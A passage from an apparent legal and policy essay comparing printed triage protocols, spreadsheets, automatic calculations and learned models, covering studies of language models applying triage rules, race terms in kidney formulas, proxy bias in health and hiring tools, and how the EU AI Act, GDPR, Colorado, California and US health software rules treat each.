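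*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by Aziz Huq, another law professor, considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, and the need to treat people as individuals. Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right, since human decisions often fall short in the same ways, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He has machine-learning tools in mind, but the proposal also suits simpler formulas. For example, if officials had compared averaged income with real payslips for a few hundred people before launching Robodebt, they would have seen the problem.

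The best argument for treating computers differently is that people want somebody to listen to them, however accurate the result. Robodebt's victims told the Royal Commission about their trauma and fear when notices and debt collectors arrived. But a human-written protocol doesn't guarantee a hearing either. Under New York's ventilator guidelines, a person could decide a patient's case without hearing from the patient.

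### When a language model applies the protocol

Hospitals can now have a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, follow a written protocol as the nurse did. This does not fit neatly into the four versions of the ventilator rule. People still write the rule, so it has an author and anyone can read it, but how the model interprets it comes from training on data.

In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) created 2,000 fictional disaster casualties and used an ordinary program to check each one's START category from the vital signs. Claude Opus 4 chose the right category for 92% of them, GPT-4 for about 82%, and a small model, Mistral 7B, for about 22%. On 54 cases that people had compiled from training materials, Claude Opus 4 was right only 66% of the time. The test was not quite fair to the models. The prompt described the four categories in general terms and left out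 START's five steps, so the test measured how closely a model's own judgment of urgency matches START.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale of urgency used in emergency departments. When the models read complete patient records, they agreed fairly well with the recorded levels, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave the models conversations between a nurse and a patient, a piece at a time, and let them choose when to decide. The best model scored 0.295 on fifty of these conversations, while three experienced clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94.

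The models mostly settled on an answer from the patient's opening complaint, and deleting later parts of the conversation barely changed their accuracy. They picked out the important facts that came later, but the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read gave the correct level a lower probability as the evidence grew. Most of the conversations were AI-written, and developers have released stronger models since, so the scores will soon be out of date.

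Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, came closest to testing whether a model follows a stated rule. They told models how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send somebody to hospital needlessly. If a miss is *r* times as bad, and *p* is the chance that the patient has an emergency, the model should refer the patient whenever *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and about 17% if a miss is five times as bad.

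The researchers inferred the cut-off each model used from its choices. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its cut-off in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's models hardly adjusted theirs when they ran without extra reasoning. Without an instruction, the cut-off varied between models, and even within the same model depending on how much it reasoned. A hospital that doesn't state its priorities would therefore adopt whatever priorities the model had, much as it adopts a triage officer's private idea of frailty.

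Triage teams in the Dutch exercise disagreed with each other, which at least showed where the guidelines were unclear. By contrast, Srirag's six language models agreed with each other more than with the right answers, and a majority vote among them did not fix the problem. A hospital that used one model to check another could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

A fairly simple precaution for protocols like START is to have a language model pull the breathing rate and pulse out of a rescuer's notes, and an ordinary program apply the five steps. The models in Srirag's study were better at finding facts than at weighing them. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) similarly reports that clinicians rated the summaries written by patient-facing triage tools more highly than the tools' triage recommendations. A nurse could check the extracted numbers against the patient, and anyone could check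 the program's steps against the printed card.

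## What changes when the rule is learned from data?

An ordinary program and a nurse with a protocol card both follow a rule that somebody wrote, but a learned model follows one that a computer derived from past cases. People who want separate laws for learned models usually make at least one of four complaints: that nobody can read the rule, that it uses stand-ins for race or disability that nobody chose, that one vendor can spread the same error across many institutions, or that the rule can go wrong after a hospital has started using it. Defenders of models argue that a model is easier to test than a person.

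### A guideline and three rivals

A German study compared a written rule with learned models on the same patients. Bartenschlager, Grieger and colleagues (2023), in *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0*, used the records of 3,543 COVID-19 patients, most of them from German hospitals, from March 2020 to January 2021. They tested four ways of deciding whether a patient in the emergency department should go home, to an ordinary ward or to intensive care:

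1. The guideline. Doctors wrote this decision tree early in the pandemic, and a German emergency medicine society recommended it. A doctor checks symptoms and vital signs, then the patient's overall condition, then blood tests and scans, and finally reviews everything together.
2. An extended guideline. The researchers stopped the tree from sending people home merely for having no symptoms, and added a point score at the end. Being over 76 adds 4 points, for example, and being male adds 1. A nurse could add up the points from a card.
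3. Learned models. The researchers trained three kinds on 58 facts about each patient.
4. A combination. Models pick out the clearer cases for intensive care and for discharge, and a doctor sorts the remaining patients with a points-based tree.

| Method | Patients sent to the right place |
|---|---|
| Guideline | 27% |
| Extended guideline | About 51% |
| Combination | About 73% |
| Learned models | Up to 78% |

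The models' lead is less impressive than it looks, because 2,454 of the 3,543 patients stayed on an ordinary ward, and a rule that sent everyone there would have been right 69% of the time. The best model beat that by nine percentage points and the combination by about four. The combination was the best at finding patients who needed intensive care, identifying up to 72% of them compared with 43% for the extended guideline. Bartenschlager and colleagues preferred it for that reason and because a doctor can follow part of how it reaches a decision.

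The 27% figure probably makes the guideline look worse than it is. Doctors wrote the guideline for everyone who walks into an emergency department, but the registry included only 124 people who went home. It also relies on a doctor's overall impression, which records cannot reproduce. Even so, rewriting the guideline closed nearly half the gap between it and the best model.

The study counted the highest level of care a patient received as the right answer. If hospitals did not give intensive care to some patients who would have benefited from it, a model was marked correct for making the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that some of the hospitals may also have been using the guideline.

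### Printed formulas fitted to data

Some rules come from data and still fit on a card. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, the same waste product that adds kidney points in SOFA. In 2009 researchers fitted a formula called CKD-EPI to the records of several thousand people whose filtration they had measured directly. For a man with creatinine above 0.9, it is:

141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

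People chose the formula's variables and form, and estimated its numbers from the data. The formula includes the last term because Black participants had, on average, higher measured filtration than other participants with the same creatinine level.

Suppose Patient E, who has had kidney disease for ten years and has a creatinine of 3.6, is a 50-year-old man. The formula estimates his kidney function at 18.6 if his doctor records him as white and 21.5 if his doctor records him as Black. American patients who are not on dialysis start earning waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20, so E would start earning it only if he were recorded as white.

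This is disparate treatment, and anybody who looked at the formula could see it. Yet a formula from 1999 had a similar term, and the two main American kidney organisations did not recommend dropping race until 2021. The national transplant network barred race-based formulas in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had received credit, averaging about two years each, according to the Associated Press.

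The replacement formula gives E 19.7 whatever his race, but it is not more accurate for everyone. Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed it, found that the old formula overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 points for Black patients and 0.5 for others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 for others. Adding a second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, reduces these errors.

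A law that defined AI as any rule derived from data would cover both this formula and Hermsen's score for SOFA and age, which are easier to read than many human-written rules. Complaints about learned models mostly concern more complicated ones, such as the models in the German study that average hundreds of decision trees.

### Can anyone read the rule?

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, argue that people cannot easily detect, prove or contest a wrong when they cannot tell which criteria led to it. They think regulators should prevent harm in advance, because anti-discrimination law mostly relies on victims to notice a violation and complain. They add that models differ in how opaque they are, and that some opacity comes from trade secrecy or from developers not making the effort to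 explain their product. Vendors can also keep short, human-written formulas secret.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that critics hold software to a standard that people do not meet. A judge or loan officer can give reasons, but those reasons do not reveal what went on in their brain, and people often invent them afterwards. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that this double standard persists because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

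Other philosophers defend a higher standard for software. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design, which nobody can do with a brain, so they bear more responsibility for it. These philosophers cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose software pushed an airliner's nose down because a single sensor had failed. Investigators needed to know how the system worked, and a statement of its "reasons" would have told them very little. That system was not a learned model, though, so the example supports inspecting any program, learned or not. Their other argument applies only to learned models. A neural network may use a combination of inputs that matches no human concept, so it may be impossible to express that combination honestly as a reason.

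The inconsistent ratings in the German and Dutch triage exercises support what Zerilli and colleagues say about human judgement. But hospitals in the pandemic were often choosing between a model and a written protocol, which is easier to inspect than either a model or a doctor's judgement. A patient with New York's chart can recalculate their triage colour, and disability organisations found Alabama's exclusions by reading them. A model made of hundreds of trees has no sentence that a complainant could quote or an official could delete.

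This is a difference in kind, because one remedy that works for a card does not work for a complex model. But the difference affects how people find and repair a fault, not what the fault does to the patient. It also matters less for faults like the creatinine error, which researchers could not measure by reading the card either.

Reading a rule also does not show that it is a good one. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why an algorithm's decision is correct, which they distinguish from seeing its inner workings. New York's colour bands are completely readable, but in the St. Louis hospitals they ranked patients hardly better than a coin toss. A doctor there could have explained exactly how a patient was placed in the yellow band without having a convincing reason why yellow patients should wait.

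### Stand-ins that nobody chose

A model can treat racial groups differently without any information about race, because other facts about people are correlated with race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor that used models to assess job applicants by how they played online games. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The vendor also tried to remove bias from each model.

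Across all 4.2 million applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of 90% passes the four-fifths rule. But the rule applies to each job separately, and 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. As far as the evidence shows, nobody picked a game in order to exclude anyone.

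Written rules can also contain stand-ins that nobody intended. Nobody put creatinine into SOFA to stand in for race, and Stanford did not mean age and a blank location to stand for being a resident. But a model can find stand-ins that no person would think of writing down. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays, and found that the models could tell which hospital an image came from and often did worse on images from elsewhere. Pneumonia was more common at one of the hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped the models score well.

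In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) examines scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. She argues that prediction by any method assumes the future will resemble the past, so a racially unequal past produces racially unequal predictions. A judge who relies on experience also predicts from the past, but less precisely. Mayson compares an algorithm to a clear mirror and a judge to a cloudy one, and says that throwing out the clear mirror "merely turns a blind eye".

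Mayson separates two causes of a racial gap. The data may distort the outcome that officials care about, as arrest records do if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. Or the outcome itself may be more common in one group because of earlier injustice. The triage researchers faced the same two possibilities, since the score could be inaccurate or one group could arrive sicker. In the second case, Mayson would leave the prediction alone and respond to it with support instead of detention. That works poorly for ventilators, because a hospital with too few machines cannot help everyone at risk.

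Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points out that a procedure that sorts people accurately reproduces an existing pattern of disadvantage in ways that a more random procedure would not. New York's wide red band, followed by a lottery, is fairly random. If Black patients arrive sicker, replacing the band with an accurate model could save more lives but give Black patients fewer ventilators. A more accurate card would have the same effect, so the model differs from the card in degree here.

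The best-known case of a bad stand-in in health care comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial tool that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. The tool did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

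The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed a problem. But at the score that qualified patients for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the manufacturer retrained the tool to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients fell by 84%. The team's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) reported the same kind of fault, a badly chosen target, in many of the other health-care tools the team had reviewed.

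The fault came from people choosing cost as the target, not from the learning. A printed card that gave patients a point for every $1,000 of past treatment would have had the same fault. The German researchers made a similar choice when they tried a fourth category, palliative care, and put every patient who had died into it. A hospital that followed such a model would offer palliative care to people who resembled those it had failed to save. With this category added, the models recognised between 7% and 31% of the intensive care patients, far fewer than before, and the researchers advised against using it.

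So written and learned rules both use stand-ins, to different degrees. A written rule has fewer, and they are usually easier to suspect, but the harmful ones in triage and health costs came from choices people made.

### One model in many places

Suppose two hospitals each wrongly turn away 10% of patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, a patient who tries both has a 1% chance of being wrongly refused by both. If the hospitals use the same rule, the chance is 10%. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if mistakes were unrelated, which gives 10 in this example. In the paper's experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Models that developers had adapted from one large general model gave mixed results.

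In the vendor's data on real decisions, the models rejected 4% of the people who applied to ten positions from all ten, which is more than unrelated decisions would produce. Some employers used the same model, but most of the overlap came from different models that judged the same stored game results. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data from an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies.

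That comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier study deliberately made its fictional applicants equally appealing, so none was a poor candidate whom every employer would sensibly reject. Real applicants differ, and careful human recruiters working separately would also agree about some of them. The vendor's data therefore show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor. People's mistakes can cluster too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that models diagnosing skin conditions from photographs tended to fail on the same images as one another, and that dermatologists did so even more.

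Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, hold that an employer does not necessarily wrong an applicant by rejecting them arbitrarily. They think the same rejection across a whole sector does wrong the applicant, even if the people shut out share no protected trait. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm shuts out more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten go without one whether or not the employers share a ranking. In their smallest example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, candidate C is left out in two of the six possible rankings, or a third. If each firm uses its own ranking, C is left out in 12 of 36 combinations, also a third.

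The same reasoning applies to ventilators, because sharing a rule changes which patients miss out but not how many machines there are. The reasoning applies less well to welfare benefits, loans or anything else where the number of recipients isn't fixed. If every agency refuses people below the same cut-off, an error in the shared rule can reduce how many people get help at all.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a variety of methods gathers more information than a single one. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan similarly argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm carries risks even when nothing unusual happens. Merging many algorithms into one could be a remedy, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that this is practical.

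Paper protocols can produce the same uniformity. Most state triage guidelines used SOFA, so patient C, who cannot speak, would have faced the same disadvantage in many states. But people apply paper protocols inconsistently, as in the Dutch exercise, so a patient could gain from going elsewhere. A computer removes that second chance whether it runs a learned model or another fixed rule, such as an automated formula. Sharing a learned model therefore differs in degree from sharing a card. It also has an advantage, because a vendor can correct a model for all its customers at once, while Alabama could not reach every hospital that had copied its template.

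### Rules that change or go out of date

Orwat and colleagues list two features of some AI systems that a card lacks. These systems can adjust their own rules as new data arrive and learn from the results of their own decisions.

The second feature could be dangerous in triage. Suppose 100 patients have a muscle disease, and 60 of them would survive with a ventilator and none without. In the first surge, a hospital gives ventilators to 50 of them, and 30 survive. If the developers retrain the model on all 100 patients and ignore who received a ventilator, it estimates their survival rate at 30%. The disease now counts against patients more heavily, so in the next surge only 20 of 100 get ventilators and 12 survive. After the model is retrained again, its estimate falls to 12%, though the survival rate with a ventilator is still 60%.

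Doctors can make the same mistake. A doctor who has watched most of these patients die might write a protocol that excludes them from treatment, and then nobody would see them recover. In both cases, the precaution is to learn only from patients who received the treatment, as researchers did when they tested SOFA by race and age.

Most of the models here do not update themselves, and a fixed model goes out of date in much the same way as a card. SOFA went about three decades without a revision while treatments changed. The German models learned from the first two waves of COVID-19, and Bartenschlager and colleagues warn that new variants or different hygiene conditions could alter the results. A complicated model may go wrong less visibly, because a doctor can notice that a blood pressure drug on the card is no longer in use, but this difference is one of degree.

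A model that keeps learning while in use differs in kind from a printed protocol because its rule can change without anyone deciding to change it. By the time a patient complains about a decision, the rule behind it may no longer exist. A printed protocol changes only when someone edits it, and the old copy survives. A hospital can remove most of this difference by saving each version of the model and approving each update.

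### Is a model easier to test?

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law sets appropriate requirements, because they force people to be specific and leave a process that outsiders can examine. An article from the business school Chicago Booth explains that regulators could require a company to keep a record of the outcome it told the algorithm to predict, the facts it let the algorithm consider, and the past cases it trained the algorithm on. In the health-cost case, the record of the outcome would have revealed the problem.

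In the hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues asked the vendor to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied for, and obtained results for 939 people. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that similar people had applied for, they estimated that an applicant would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were unrelated. The same test isn't possible with human recruiters, since nobody could ask 495 of them to judge the same 939 people, and their answers might also change from one day to the next.

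Researchers have also tested written triage rules by running New York's and Pittsburgh's protocols on old hospital records. Ease of testing makes a learned rule different in kind from unaided judgement, but a learned rule is mostly no easier to test than a written protocol that leaves little to judgement, because any fixed rule gives the same answer to the same patient.

A written protocol can be easier to test than a learned rule. SOFA is public, and anyone with hospital records can check it. To study the hiring models, the researchers needed an agreement with the vendor that required them to keep some company information confidential and let them use the data only until the end of 2025. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The vendor's own researchers had already tested the models, but found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny because they had combined the data for all the jobs.

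A rerun also tests only the rule. The hiring data contain the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' final choices, and the ventilator simulations assume that triage officers would have followed the chart. To find out what happened to applicants or patients, an investigator needs records of what people did with the score, whether it came from a model or a card.

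## Which decision procedures do current AI laws cover?

AI laws in Europe and the United States separate software from paper in different ways. Under the EU's AI Act, coverage depends mainly on how a system got its rule. Under Europe's data-protection law and California's privacy rules, it depends on whether a person really makes the decision, and under Colorado's law, on whether a computer's output affects the outcome. None of these AI rules covers a printed card, and most can cover a learned model, but they differ on spreadsheets and automatic calculations.

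### What counts as AI in the EU

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons [human beings] to automatically execute operations".

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they make clear whether the definition covers most of the four versions of the ventilator rule. The printed card falls outside it because the card is not a machine. Ordinary spreadsheet software without AI features also falls outside, as "basic data processing". The automatic calculation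 in the patient record should fall outside too, because it follows fixed, human-programmed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage.

The automatic calculation is slightly harder to classify than the spreadsheet, because the Commission also counts some systems that don't learn as AI. Its example is the early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which programmers built by encoding doctors' knowledge and which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. A program that labels patients red, yellow or blue does something similar. The likely difference is that an expert system searches or combines many encoded rules, while a SOFA program adds six numbers. But the same guidelines also mention "non-AI" expert systems in medical devices, so a software version of the German emergency department guideline, with its branching questions, could be classified either way.

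A learned model with hundreds of decision trees is clearly an AI system, but a simpler formula fitted to data may not be. The Commission places some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition, and treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the odds of death from patient records, but the Commission's passage is about speeding up mathematical optimisation, so it is unclear whether a hospital's mortality formula would also be excluded. If it were, a rule whose weights came entirely from data could fall outside the Act.

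A language model that applies the five START steps is an AI system because its developers trained it on data, even though people wrote the steps. An ordinary program that applies the same steps is not an AI system, though it would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Emergency triage as a high-risk use

The EU AI Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. Its main duties, such as human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (point 5(d)).

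The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, give the example of AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing a clinical assessment. A triage tool that is also a medical device can be high-risk by a separate route if the product-safety laws in Annex I require an outside body to assess it. If they do not, Annex III still applies.

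A model that allocates ventilators on an intensive care ward is a less certain case, since the draft's examples concern emergency departments and emergency calls. Point 5(a), on eligibility for essential public services, might cover it instead. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists a system that divides limited home-care hours among eligible people. A council that divided the same hours with a printed points sheet would have no duties under the Act.

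In the European Commission's reading, an AI system's risk classification depends only on its intended purpose, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A model that advised Pittsburgh's triage officer would therefore be as high-risk as one that assigned ventilators by itself. Systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can be exempt from the high-risk class unless they profile people.

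The draft exempts a system that shows rescuers where casualties are and what their body temperature is, as long as it doesn't rank them. If, as a precaution, a hospital lets a language model only extract the numbers for an ordinary START program, the model might also qualify for the exception because it doesn't evaluate anyone. However, the Commission denies the exception to functions that contribute to outputs which materially influence an individual case, and the program's colour code depends on the extracted numbers. The hospital might therefore have to treat the model as high-risk even though the Act doesn't cover the START rule.

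A hospital can also make a system high-risk by changing its use. AI that estimates healing times to manage beds is not high-risk under the draft. Some American triage plans gave lower priority to patients who were likely to need a ventilator for longer. A hospital that used the bed estimates to prioritize patients this way could take on the duties of the system's provider, the company responsible for putting it on the market, because the European Commission applies those duties to anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

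### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 (law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products under Annex I start on August 2, 2028.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

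According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by another law firm, an Annex III system on the market before December 2, 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody modifies them. A private hospital that buys a triage model in November 2027 and never changes it could use it indefinitely without these duties. If the vendor redesigned the model to correct an error like SOFA's for younger patients, the duties might then apply.

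The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias in AI. Data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as race and health, which researchers need to compare death rates between groups. The amended Act gives a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias in AI models and systems, where strictly necessary and under safeguards such as access limits and timely deletion. It does not require anyone to check for bias. A hospital that wanted to check a printed card for the same bias would need a different legal basis.

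### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, does not mention AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Even when an exception applies, a person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Automated decisions that use health data need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

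Because of the word "solely", a hospital or bank could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving SCHUFA's score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

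The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The law firm TLT notes that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score's logic and the bank would lack the information to do so.

If triage officers nearly always followed the ranking in the patient record, the same reasoning would make the ranking an automated decision, whether the software used a fixed formula or a learned model. The reasoning might even apply to the spreadsheet, because the nurse only types in the measurements and the computer produces the seven. If the seven settles who gets the ventilator, the nurse has hardly made a decision. The court in SCHUFA did not need to rule on such a spreadsheet, so applying the judgment to one would extend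 it. Article 22 does not apply to the card, because the nurse does the scoring. The GDPR does cover paper records in a filing system, so a patient could still ask to see the completed card and have a wrong measurement corrected.

The Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in a separate package of changes to data law. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital-rights network EDRi, a draft compromise among the member states dropped that proposal.

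### Colorado's narrower duties and wider definition

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. Its definition of AI resembled the EU's, covering systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The Act would have required developers and users to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Organisations using high-risk systems would also have had to run a risk-management programme, regularly assess each system's impact and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the Act with Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Polis signed on May 14.

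The new law drops all of those duties and keeps mainly notices, explanations, corrections of wrong data and human review, but it covers more kinds of software. The Colorado General Assembly replaced the language about inference with a definition covering any technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that helps someone decide about an individual. A fixed formula uses computation, so the definition now includes the automatic calculation, even though people wrote its entire rule.

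The law applies when the technology materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the choice. Suppose an employer's software scores 200 job applicants and a manager interviews the top 20. The ranking has materially influenced the result for the applicant in 21st place. If the manager instead reads all 200 files, makes a choice, and only then looks at the scores without changing anything, the scores have not materially influenced the decision. A rejected applicant would find it hard to tell which of these happened.

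The new exemption for calculators and simple spreadsheets applies however much they influence the decision. The 2024 Act also excluded these tools, but only when they were not a substantial factor in the decision. The new exemption leaves borderline cases. For example, an employee might call a web page that adds up a 24-point score a calculator, while a regulator might call it software that generates a score.

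The law sets a stricter standard for human review. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. The appeal in Pittsburgh's protocol, in which the triage team recalculates the same score, would not meet this standard if the law applied to it.

The law exempts hospitals covered by the federal health-privacy law from most of its requirements, except in employment decisions. These hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with their other notices about patient rights. They must disclose more when the technology helps decide who gets financial assistance. Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees are also exempt from most of the law.

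Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation sixty days to correct a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of the work, assuming it would take two-fifths of a full-time employee. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the duties are due to begin, and may write rules on what "materially influence" means.

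### California's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Businesses must give notice before using it, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

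A person's involvement takes a tool outside the rules only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. In the example of the 200 applicants, a manager who simply telephones the top 20 lets the software decide about the other 180, while a manager who studies the scores and the files, and sometimes disagrees with the scores, does not. Colorado's law could cover both cases if the scores affected who got an interview.

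California's and Colorado's rules both exclude calculators and spreadsheets, but California's exclude them only if they do not replace human decision-making. California's rules therefore cover a spreadsheet whose total determines the decision, while Colorado's law might not. An employer that uses a learned model can avoid California's rules by having a competent person make the decision, but that would not be enough to avoid the EU's AI Act.

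These rules would rarely help a patient, because they apply to for-profit businesses and the underlying privacy law excludes most information that medical-privacy laws already protect.

### American health software

Two sets of federal rules apply to software in hospitals, and neither depends on whether the software decides who gets scarce care.

ONC, the government's health technology office, certifies electronic record systems. Since January 2025, certified systems have had to show users certain facts about the decision tools their developers supply. The office distinguishes predictive tools, such as learned models, from evidence-based tools, which apply rules from sources such as clinical guidelines. An automatic SOFA calculation is an evidence-based tool.

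The list for an evidence-based tool has thirteen items, including who developed it, who paid for it, and whether it uses race, sex or date of birth. The list for a predictive tool has thirty-one, with added details of the training data and tests of accuracy and fairness. People often compare this longer list to a nutrition label and call it a model card. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the model-card requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

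For SOFA, the shorter list would be accurate but not very helpful. It would show that the tool uses neither race nor date of birth. It would not count the creatinine points as a use of race, although they overstate the risk for some Black patients. It would also make the omission of age look like an advantage, although that omission causes SOFA's largest errors.

The other set of rules covers medical devices. The FDA regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but an allocation tool can fall outside these rules in several ways. For example, in 2016 Congress excluded software for the administrative support of health facilities, including software that analyses past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The health-cost tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fits that description fairly closely, although its scores decided which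 patients got extra help.

Congress also excluded some software that gives doctors recommendations, provided that they can review the basis for themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A SOFA display that lists all six component scores would probably meet this condition. A model made of hundreds of trees may not, so opacity makes it more likely that the FDA's rules apply. The FDA has also chosen not to enforce device rules against software that does simple clinical calculations, and lists the Glasgow Coma Scale as an example. It would therefore not review an app that gives patient C, who cannot speak, a coma score of 11.

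### The four versions under each law

The table shows how the laws would probably treat each version of the rule. The Colorado and California entries are for an employer that uses the score to rank job applicants, because those states' laws mostly do not cover hospitals' decisions about patients.

| Law | Printed card | Spreadsheet | Automatic calculation | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | No | Probably not | Probably, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
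| GDPR Article 22 | No | Arguable, if staff nearly always follow the total | Yes, if staff nearly always follow it | Yes, if staff nearly always follow it |
| Colorado, employer | No | No, if a person analyses it | Yes, if it affects the outcome | Yes, if it affects the outcome |
| California, employer | No | Only if it replaces human decision-making | Only if it replaces human decision-making | Only if it replaces human decision-making |
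| US record certification | No | No | Shorter list of facts | Longer list, which the 2025 proposal would remove |
| US device rules | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

The laws disagree most clearly about the automatic calculation. An applicant it ranks 21st would get an explanation in Colorado, might get one in California depending on how the manager behaved, and would get none under the EU's AI Act. In Europe, the applicant could still rely on the GDPR if the employer simply followed the ranking.

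### Harms that would trigger no duty

The next table shows what each law would have required if it had been fully in force, in the relevant place, when the harms involving the pandemic protocols and related systems occurred. "None" means the law would have imposed no duty on anyone because of the tool.

| Harm | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado | California | US software rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
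| Alabama's and Tennessee's exclusion lists | None | None | None | None | None |
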